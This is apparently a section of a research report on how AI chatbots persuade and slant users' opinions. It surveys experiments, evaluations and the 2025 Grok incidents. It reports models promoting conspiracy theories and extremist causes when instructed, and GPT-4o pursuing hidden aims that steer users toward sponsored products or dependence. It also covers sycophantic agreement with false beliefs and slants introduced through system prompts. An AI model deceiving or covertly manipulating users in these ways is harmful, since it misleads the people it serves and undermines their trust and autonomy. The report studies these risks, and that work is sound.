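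The results for trust are less clear. In Study 1, agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking (p = 0.028 for the difference). The difference in Study 2 was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The abstract also reports greater trust after promotion, but a sentence about the pooled data has the reverse. It is uncertain whether misleading conversations raise trust more than accurate ones, and any difference is probably small. In Study 1, trust rose even among people who talked to a model that was allowed to lie, but they gave this rating before learning of the deception.

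### Which models agree to mislead

Study 4 tested four frontier models, with their normal safeguards in place, on the remaining 1,272 participants. Three of the models promoted conspiracy theories when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly did not, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to convince. This fall is as large as the effect of deliberate debunking in the other studies, which suggests that GPT-5.2 often argued against the theory instead of declining to discuss it. GPT-4o, also made by OpenAI, almost always complied, so one developer's models can respond very differently to the same kind of request.

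Researchers can also measure a model's willingness to mislead without exposing anyone to its arguments. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) for this purpose in *It's the Thought that Counts*. The test instructs a model to persuade a user of a statement, and a second language model plays a user who disagrees. A third model judges whether each message attempts to persuade, whether or not it would work. Its judgments matched those of humans 84% of the time. The test covers 600 statements, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes.

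The researchers, several of whom work at the safety organization FAR.AI, developed the test because earlier benchmarks measured whether persuasion succeeded, not whether a model would attempt it. Leading models almost always refuse when a user asks for help with a serious crime, but in the test many were willing to persuade someone else to commit one. In the first results, reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), even the cautious Claude Opus 4 tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join the terrorist group ISIS.

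The researchers told Google about the problem, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme statements less often, by more than 50 percentage points. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the newer Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade on clearly harmful topics, including mass murder and human trafficking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied.

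Gemini attempted persuasion on about 90% of these topics when it reasoned little before answering, and on about 25% when it reasoned a lot. The rate was 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one about a research study and one urging the model to try as hard as possible. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning did not lower the rate for every model, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were near zero at every setting.

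Even the two more cautious models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for a conspiracy theory or for giving an AI more control. Earlier models refused almost none. GPT-5.2 refused more often in Study 4, which may have been because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since GPT-5.1 or because the prompt openly allowed lying. Nobody has tested both versions with the same prompt.

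People can also avoid the safeguards of commercial services by using open models. In a short course project, Begmuratov repeated part of the APE test on four open models and found that they tried to persuade users of 85% to 100% of 100 conspiracy statements. He also observed that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek.

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rumour have not told it to mislead them, and models do much better without that instruction. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in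 fact shelled, and all the chatbots pointed out the mistake. The AI summaries at the top of search results did less well, but they also challenged the false stories more often than not.

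## How alignment choices pass a slant on to users

In most experiments so far, the model had instructions to persuade. Most people use a chatbot for facts, advice or help with a letter, and nobody has told it to change their minds. Its answers can still have a slant, a consistent tendency to favour one side of a disputed question. The slant may come from the model's training text, but developers can also add one at several points, often without meaning to.

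### Where a slant can enter

A slant may enter through the choice of raters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. Models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. OpenAI's raters were also mostly well educated, so they may have passed on their own views, but the comparison cannot separate their influence from that of other changes in training.

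Some developers replace many of the raters with written principles, which a second model uses to grade answers. The wording of these principles may have effects that their writer does not foresee. In the research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues described earlier, grading instructions meant to promote social harmony rewarded answers that left users' factual errors uncorrected. Rewarding a friendly tone can have a similar effect. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm agreed more often with users' false beliefs. In both cases the model favours what the user already thinks, so two users with opposite views can each get a slanted answer.

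Developers also decide which questions a model should decline. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave a political questionnaire to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The neutral version refused to take a position on 76% of the questions, while versions told to be conservative or liberal refused 6% and 0%. The neutral version still influenced people. After asking it about two little-known policies that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable to them, possibly just because they had learned what the policies were for.

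### A line in a system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest of these choices to study, because an outsider who has the text can remove one line and see what changes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, using the public prompt for "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses xAI's model Grok to give readers background on a post.

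The researchers took 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, and had Grok explain each post five times. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported. For the pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For the pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok backed pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38).

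Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn and found that only one increased the pro-life tilt, the one asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of disapproval). Removing it eliminated about 20 of the 24 points, and the remaining tilt was no longer statistically significant.

The guideline does not mention abortion, so its effect on this topic would have been hard to predict even for someone who had read the prompt. The result does not show that X wanted a pro-life tilt, or that the claims were false. The researchers ran the published prompt themselves instead of recording what X's users saw, and they did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's opinion.

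### How to measure a slant

Researchers disagree about how to measure slant. The simplest method is to ask a model for its opinions, as Santurkar and colleagues did. But few users ask a chatbot what it thinks of gun control, and a model that declines to answer most of the questions leaves researchers little to score. Another method is to look for slant in ordinary tasks.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used both methods. They asked nine models to write or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Software trained on labelled examples then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If $x_i$ is the score of post $i$ before editing and $y_i$ the score afterwards, the slant added by the edit is

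$$\beta_i = y_i - x_i$$

A post that goes from 0.70 to 0.78, for example, has gained 0.08. The researchers averaged these differences for each model and topic and found that every model added a slant on at least some topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B made short posts significantly more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable.

The opinions that models stated when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with the slant of their edits. For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to edit posts against it. A developer who checked only a model's stated opinions would have missed that slant.

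The scores may partly measure tone. Gemma made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as a preference for one party. Polishing a post may make it sound more positive whatever its topic, especially if preference training has rewarded a pleasant tone. As a check, the researchers told the models to adopt increasingly conservative views, and the slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. This shows that the scores respond to political content, but it doesn't rule out that they also respond to tone.

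Editing can also remove a writer's firm view, leaving an essay that is neutral but no longer says what the writer thinks. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. In a separate test on essays written in 2021, models changed the meaning even when the researchers asked them only to correct the grammar.

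### Writing assistants and their users' opinions

A slanted edit changes the opinion a person's text expresses. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a slanted assistant also changes the writer's own opinion. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words one at a time. For some participants, a hidden prompt made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for others that it is bad.

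Independent judges then labelled every sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they were not just accepting suggestions to finish sooner. The effect was larger among those who wrote quickly, but it was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

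In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average opinion moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half the shift of about 0.5 in the posts.

Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10% of those who agreed with it said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The slant may be harder to notice than in a debate because each suggestion is only a sentence or two and continues the user's own text.

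The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant. Its full-sentence suggestions took the intended side 86% of the time, which is far more one-sided than most commercial products are likely to be. They also picked a topic on which few people have fixed views. The experiment therefore shows that a writing assistant can change opinions, but not how much ordinary assistants change them.

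Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments explain only part of the effect.

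About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may differ from the other participants. But in the earlier experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, which would make those who accepted none look less influenced than they were.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, offers a possible explanation. It found that suggestions drew writers' attention while they were working out what to say, and influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next. Someone who rejects a suggested sentence about fairness in university admissions may still go on to write about fairness. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her own experiments could not identify the mechanism either. People may also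 adjust their opinions to match what they have just written.

### Whether warnings help

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, so they could measure how far each person's views changed. Opinions again shifted towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. As Dolan reports, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

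Warnings worked better in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed the model to persuade them truthfully. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and seen a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from the other party. The warning removed 28% of the effect (95% interval 16% to 40%).

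Differences between the experiments could explain the results. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the model was biased against their side, which gave them a reason to resist. A more general notice, that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this, reduced persuasion significantly less. People in a conversation can also argue back, and those who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. A writer using autocomplete has no one to argue with. If suggestions work by changing what comes to mind, knowing that they are biased does not bring back the ideas they crowded out.

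In the second case, the warning made people less receptive to a model that was correcting their mistakes. A warning about a slant can make users more resistant to good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Partisan chatbots

Fisher and colleagues tested how a chatbot's political slant affects people who use it to gather information. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They didn't tell participants that the model might be biased or show them the instructions that made it partisan. Nobody told participants to debate the model, and in one task 81% of first messages were questions about what the topic was.

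In that task, participants discussed obscure policies such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Compared with members of their own party who talked to the neutral version, Democrats who talked to the conservative version became more favourable to conservative policies, and Republicans who talked to the liberal version became less favourable to them. On liberal policies, the conservative version multiplied the odds of a bigger move in the conservative direction by about four for both parties. The liberal version moved people no further than the neutral one on these policies, possibly because the neutral one had already moved them in the liberal direction.

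In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, got the chatbot's comments, talked to it and decided again. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
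|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These changes are measured from each person's first budget. The differences from people who used the neutral version were statistically significant for education in both groups, for veterans among Democrats and for public safety among Republicans. The other changes were in the same direction but are less certain, because there were only about 50 people in each combination of party and chatbot.

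People who noticed the bias were influenced no less than those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign who noticed the bias or who knew more about AI, so they cannot tell whether teaching people about AI would protect them. The slant was deliberately strong, as it was with the writing assistants. The result matters for ordinary chatbots mainly because it shows that people looking for information do not automatically reject an answer slanted against their politics.

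### Unintended slants, declared policies and concealed aims

When a user asks how to invest her savings, a chatbot might recommend a particular fund in the same words for any of three reasons. The fund's name may have been common in the training text, with nobody intending the recommendation. The chatbot may belong to a bank that openly says it recommends its own funds. Or the operator may have instructed the model to promote the fund and present the advice as impartial.

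The cases call for different responses. A developer can find and reduce an unintended slant by testing. A user can allow for a declared policy, as she would with a newspaper that supports a party, provided she knows about it and can predict its effects. Publishing a guideline, as X did, helps little if readers never see it or cannot predict that it will affect claims about abortion. A user cannot allow for a concealed aim, so it fits this report's definition of manipulation even if every statement about the fund is true.

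Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured the effect of a chatbot's hidden aims on 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person chose an everyday question about a subject such as money, work, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. For some, the model had a hidden aim that would harm the user, such as steering them towards sponsored products or making them depend on the chatbot. For others, the hidden aim was prosocial, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives or encouraging support from friends. For a control group, the model had no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

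| Hidden aim | Average change in belief, generic answers | Average change in belief, personalized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | +3.5 | −0.5 |

For the groups with a hidden aim, a positive number means that people moved toward that aim. Harmful aims moved beliefs by about ten points, while prosocial aims had no clear effect. As Shen and colleagues explain, most people probably already agreed that it is sensible to compare prices or see friends, so they had little room to move. The difference therefore does not mean that models are better at promoting harm. Personalization made no significant difference, which agrees with the small gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found in political conversations.

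The paper also reports that hidden aims moved beliefs by 5.83 points overall, but the four figures in the table average about 4.2. Reversing the sign of the prosocial groups' figures brings the average to 5.8. The separate figures for harmful and prosocial aims are therefore a better guide than the combined one.

Auditors may struggle to find such aims in commercial products. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found that automatic detection becomes unreliable when the behaviour is rare, whether someone intended it or it arose by accident in training.

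### Do models persuade without being told to?

A developer might also create a persuasive model without giving it any aim. The control groups in the table are some evidence against this. Beliefs did not change with personalized answers and rose by 3.5 points with generic ones, but the rise was no longer significant in a second test that makes fewer assumptions about the data (p = 0.056). Shen and colleagues list the rise among their main findings, but in their detailed analysis they describe it as at most a modest drift.

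In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied models' attempts to persuade rather than the effects of those attempts. They tried to give models certain personality traits, then checked whether the models began persuading without being asked. Adjusting the models' internal activations at run time did not reliably increase attempts, but fine-tuning the models to show the same traits did.

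Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples of persuasion that covered only harmless topics, and it became more inclined to persuade on controversial and harmful topics too. A company that trains a model on its best sales conversations could therefore get one that also pushes opinions on vaccines, even if the training data never mentioned them. This example is an extrapolation, since they did not test commercial sales models or measure whether anyone changed their mind.

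### A comparison with deliberative polls

Influence that users did not ask for can also be good for them. Someone who discusses a tax proposal with a chatbot may change her mind because she now understands it. To separate this from harmful influence, researchers need a standard that does not depend on their own opinions.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls as that standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts with competing views, and then state their opinions again. The change shows what people think after considering an issue carefully together.

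The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the rules for chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said they had changed their views.

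After conversations with a model, support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who talked about travel, but that group was a third of the size, so a real relationship would have been harder to detect.

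This is evidence that ordinary conversations with these models do not push opinions in arbitrary directions. It also counts against the idea that chatbot influence is always harmful, since people's opinions shifted roughly as they do after hearing balanced arguments. But it does not show that the new opinions are correct, or that people reached them the way participants in a deliberative poll do. Experts choose the briefing material for these polls, and their choices can be biased too. If the models learned from similar sources, the models and the briefing material could lean the same way.

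A correlation can also miss a slant that affects every proposal equally. Suppose a higher rating is more left-wing on each of three proposals, and a deliberative poll moves opinion on them by +1, 0 and −1 points. If a model moves opinion by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5, the correlation is perfect, even though each of the model's shifts is half a point further left than the poll's. To find such a slant, researchers also have to compare the sizes of the changes.

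One difference was that the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while conversations with the models left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more than a person from the other party would, but they did not test this. Participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to people who disagree with them, while chatbot users usually talk to the model alone.

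The six models did not differ significantly overall in their effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others. Hewitt and colleagues note that earlier research also found that models' political biases were highly correlated. Someone who suspects a slant and asks a second chatbot may therefore get the same slant.

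## What changes when one model serves very many people

A financial adviser who is too fond of gold can mislead a few hundred clients. Another may be too fond of bonds, and across thousands of advisers these biases partly cancel out. A chatbot that favours gold passes the same bias to everyone who asks it about savings. Each client is no worse off than with the human adviser who favours gold, but the combined effect on the market is far larger.

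### Why a shared slant does not average out

Suppose $N$ advisers have equally many listeners, and each adviser's slant moves those listeners by some number of points, positive towards one side of an issue and negative towards the other. The slants are equally likely to favour either side and have a standard deviation of $s$ points. Any two advisers' slants have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average slant, $\bar{a}$, is then

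$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{a}) = r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{N}$$

The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, because individual slants cancel out. The first term stays the same however many advisers there are. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of the average slant. With $s = 5$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the average slant is typically 0.05 points if the advisers' slants are unrelated, but 5 points if they all pass on one model's answers.

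| Correlation between slants | Typical average slant, 10,000 advisers | Typical average slant, 6 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.8 | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points |

Human advisers read the same newspapers and attend similar schools, so their slants are always at least slightly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves ten times as much overall slant as no correlation would. If the true correlation among humans is 0.1, replacing them all with one model would roughly triple the typical overall slant, rather than multiply it by a hundred as it would if their slants were uncorrelated.

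The last column could describe six chatbots from competing developers, each with the same number of users. If the models leaned in unrelated directions, the typical slant would be less than half that of a single model. But Hewitt and colleagues noted that models' political biases are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, a figure invented for illustration, the typical slant would be almost as large with six models as with one.

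One advantage of a shared slant is that the model's developer can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody could do for 10,000 advisers with different leanings.

### From one conversation to a whole population

How much a slant moves a population depends on how many people it reaches and how long its effect lasts:

$$\text{population shift} = \text{share reached} \times \text{immediate shift} \times \text{share that lasts}$$

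OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. Suppose 5% of them, or 60 million people, discuss one issue with the model, and its slant moves them by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If 14% of this shift lasts, as in the longest follow-up described earlier, those 60 million people end up 0.28 points from where they would have been, and the average over all users moves by 0.014 points. The table varies these invented inputs.

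| Share who discuss the issue | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Lasting shift in those who discuss it | Shift across all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 14% | 0.28 points | 0.014 points |
| 5% | 2 points | 36% | 0.72 points | 0.036 points |
| 5% | 10 points | 14% | 1.4 points | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 14% | 0.28 points | 0.14 points |
| 5% | 2 points | 100% | 2 points | 0.1 points |
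| 50% | 10 points | 100% | 10 points | 5 points |

No single change makes the result large. To get the 5 points in the last row, half of all users would have to discuss the same issue shortly before a vote and shift their views about as much as participants did in experiments where the model was trying to persuade them.

A small average shift in opinion can still change which side many people are on. If the opinions of those 60 million people were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a shift of 0.28 points would move about 168,000 of them across the midpoint. They would rarely decide an outcome if they were scattered over the world, but they might if they all lived in one country with a close election.

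The calculation assumes one conversation per person, but people return to a chatbot every week or every day. Let $d$ be the shift from each conversation and $q$ the share of the accumulated shift that survives until the next one. If the effects add up, the shift just after a conversation settles at

$$\frac{d}{1-q}$$

With $d = 2$, this comes to 3.1 points if conversations are monthly and 36% of the shift survives each month. If conversations are weekly and the shift fades at the same rate, about 77% survives each week, and the shift settles at 8.9 points. That is more than thirty times the 0.28 points left by a single conversation.

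Repeated contact therefore matters if a model leans the same way every time, conversations come faster than their effects fade, and each conversation adds something. The last condition is the most doubtful. With daily conversations the formula gives about 60 points, which is hardly believable, because a user who has heard an argument ten times has little left to learn from it. She may also start to discount the source, as quiz takers did with Claude. But she may come to trust a chatbot she uses every day more than a stranger in an experiment. The experiments described so far mostly tested a single conversation, so they don't show which tendency is stronger.

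### Two changes to Grok

Two incidents involving Grok in 2025 show how quickly one company's change to its model can reach everyone who uses it. Grok answers questions publicly on X, so outsiders could watch both incidents happen.

On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a passage about attacks on white farmers. Users noticed the problem and xAI fixed the prompt the same day.

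xAI explained the incident nearly two days after the change. According to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025), the company blamed an employee who had got round its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock. The answers echoed views that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had often posted himself, but xAI did not say who had made the change or why. It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

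The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on the 7th, with an update to the software that feeds instructions and posts to the model. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it noticed the problem that morning. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that the update was active for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. the next afternoon.

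To find the cause, xAI removed lines from Grok's instructions and tested the results. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company blamed three lines. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

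xAI said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model. But Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. Both explanations may be partly right. Instructions to match a hateful thread can only produce fluent hate speech if the model has learned to write it.

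The May change gave everyone the same message, while the July change led Grok to amplify what users had already posted. The July change was closer to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI had withdrawn that April.

Users caught both changes quickly because the answers were strange. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about white genocide. She told the Associated Press that someone had apparently hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. A more careful change would have affected only answers about South Africa, varied their wording, and slanted them through emphasis and choice of sources. The guideline described in the previous section tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion without mentioning abortion.

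A user who sees one answer at a time could hardly detect such a change. Suppose half of a model's answers on an issue favour one side, and a new prompt raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance, a researcher would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

answers from before the change and as many from after it. The developer has those answers. An outsider has to collect them in advance, without knowing which issue to watch.

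### Who gains the power to persuade

After the May incident with Grok, the investor Paul Graham wrote that it would be very bad if the people who controlled widely used AIs "editorialized" them on the fly, a worry that predates Grok. Friends and partners probably influence people's views more than advertisements do, partly because they spend so much time together. No campaign can afford to give every voter a companion, but a chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once. Users can also come to trust a chatbot because it is right about things they can check, such as a recipe or a train time, and then trust it on questions they can't check. Whoever trains the model or writes its system prompt has a great deal of control over how it answers those questions.

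This argument does not require AI to be more persuasive than people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomized trials, published in December 2023, which found AI about as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour. Even then, an operator could run any number of copies for far less than human persuaders would cost.

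The stronger results from 2026 make the argument more urgent. In *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses the experiments with debaters and canvassers and concludes that if AI can out-persuade people, "those who control AI can change society". He warns that leaving this ability to the market would make advertising far more effective, while reserving it for governments would help authoritarian ones stay in power. He also quotes Hackenburg and colleagues, who say persuasive AI could consolidate the influence of powerful groups, but cheap access could help small charities, public defenders and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

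The second outcome depends on who chooses the message. If every campaign can rent an equally persuasive model, the campaigns' efforts may partly cancel out, as rival advertisements do. Nothing similar offsets a slant in the model's ordinary answers, because a user who asks for a summary of a tax bill does not expect a debate and hears no reply from the other side. Wide access therefore limits the power of a developer's customers more than the developer's own.

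Other people may also try to influence what the model tells its users. In *AI #191*, Zvi quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asks how AI firms will respond when powerful parties press them to slant their models. Hanson was discussing AI in the courtroom, but the question applies wherever many people depend on a few models. Outsiders can also target the material that models read. One prediction on Schneier on Security is that people will increasingly write for AIs to appear in their answers, much as website owners now write for search engines.

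In *Language models are persuasive - and that's a good thing*, Tom Stafford takes a more hopeful view of persuasion by facts, but he also describes a pessimistic possibility. If models persuade best with facts, political groups will compete to supply facts that suit them, and may try to capture the institutions that produce facts. Controlling statistics offices, journals and news archives would then also give these groups influence over models.

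### The price of attention

A model can only influence people who listen to it, and voters, unlike paid study participants, can close the chat window. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of this difficulty in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30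 to 60 seconds.

The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk with a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms and others that offered $1 for a conversation, and calculated what it would cost to pay people on Prolific, a survey site. Dividing the cost of each contact by its lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
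|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid conversation | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 offered | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage in this estimate comes almost entirely from Chen and colleagues' assumption that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, while a chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts. The published version, which Simon cites as a sign of how cheap AI persuasion has become, puts the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 for a chatbot and $100 for an advertisement. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

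At the prices in the table, chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their effect. If chatbots kept half of theirs, they would cost $96 to $148, and their price advantage would roughly disappear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too generous to the chatbot, since people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than the survey participants. They chose the low figure for advertisements because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate those effects. The "persuaded voters" are people who came to support a policy, and the experiments did not measure how anyone voted.

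Reaching enough people is another obstacle. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered money, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing this advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000, compared with 21,000 for a month of YouTube advertisements seen by 42 million. The two methods would therefore persuade nearly the same share of the people who see the advertisements.

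These figures address the fear that a campaign could flood a country with persuasive chatbots. They apply much less to a developer whose assistant people already use every day. Such a developer doesn't have to pay for people's attention, and slanting an answer adds almost nothing to its cost. The developer's influence is limited mainly because most people use the assistant for other things, so only a small share may discuss any one political issue with it.

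### What Anthropic found in real conversations

The best evidence from everyday use concerns personal beliefs and decisions more than politics. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment and distinguish the potential for it from cases where it visibly happened.

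One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort a user's view of reality was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example would be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and that a user had acted in a way that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it.

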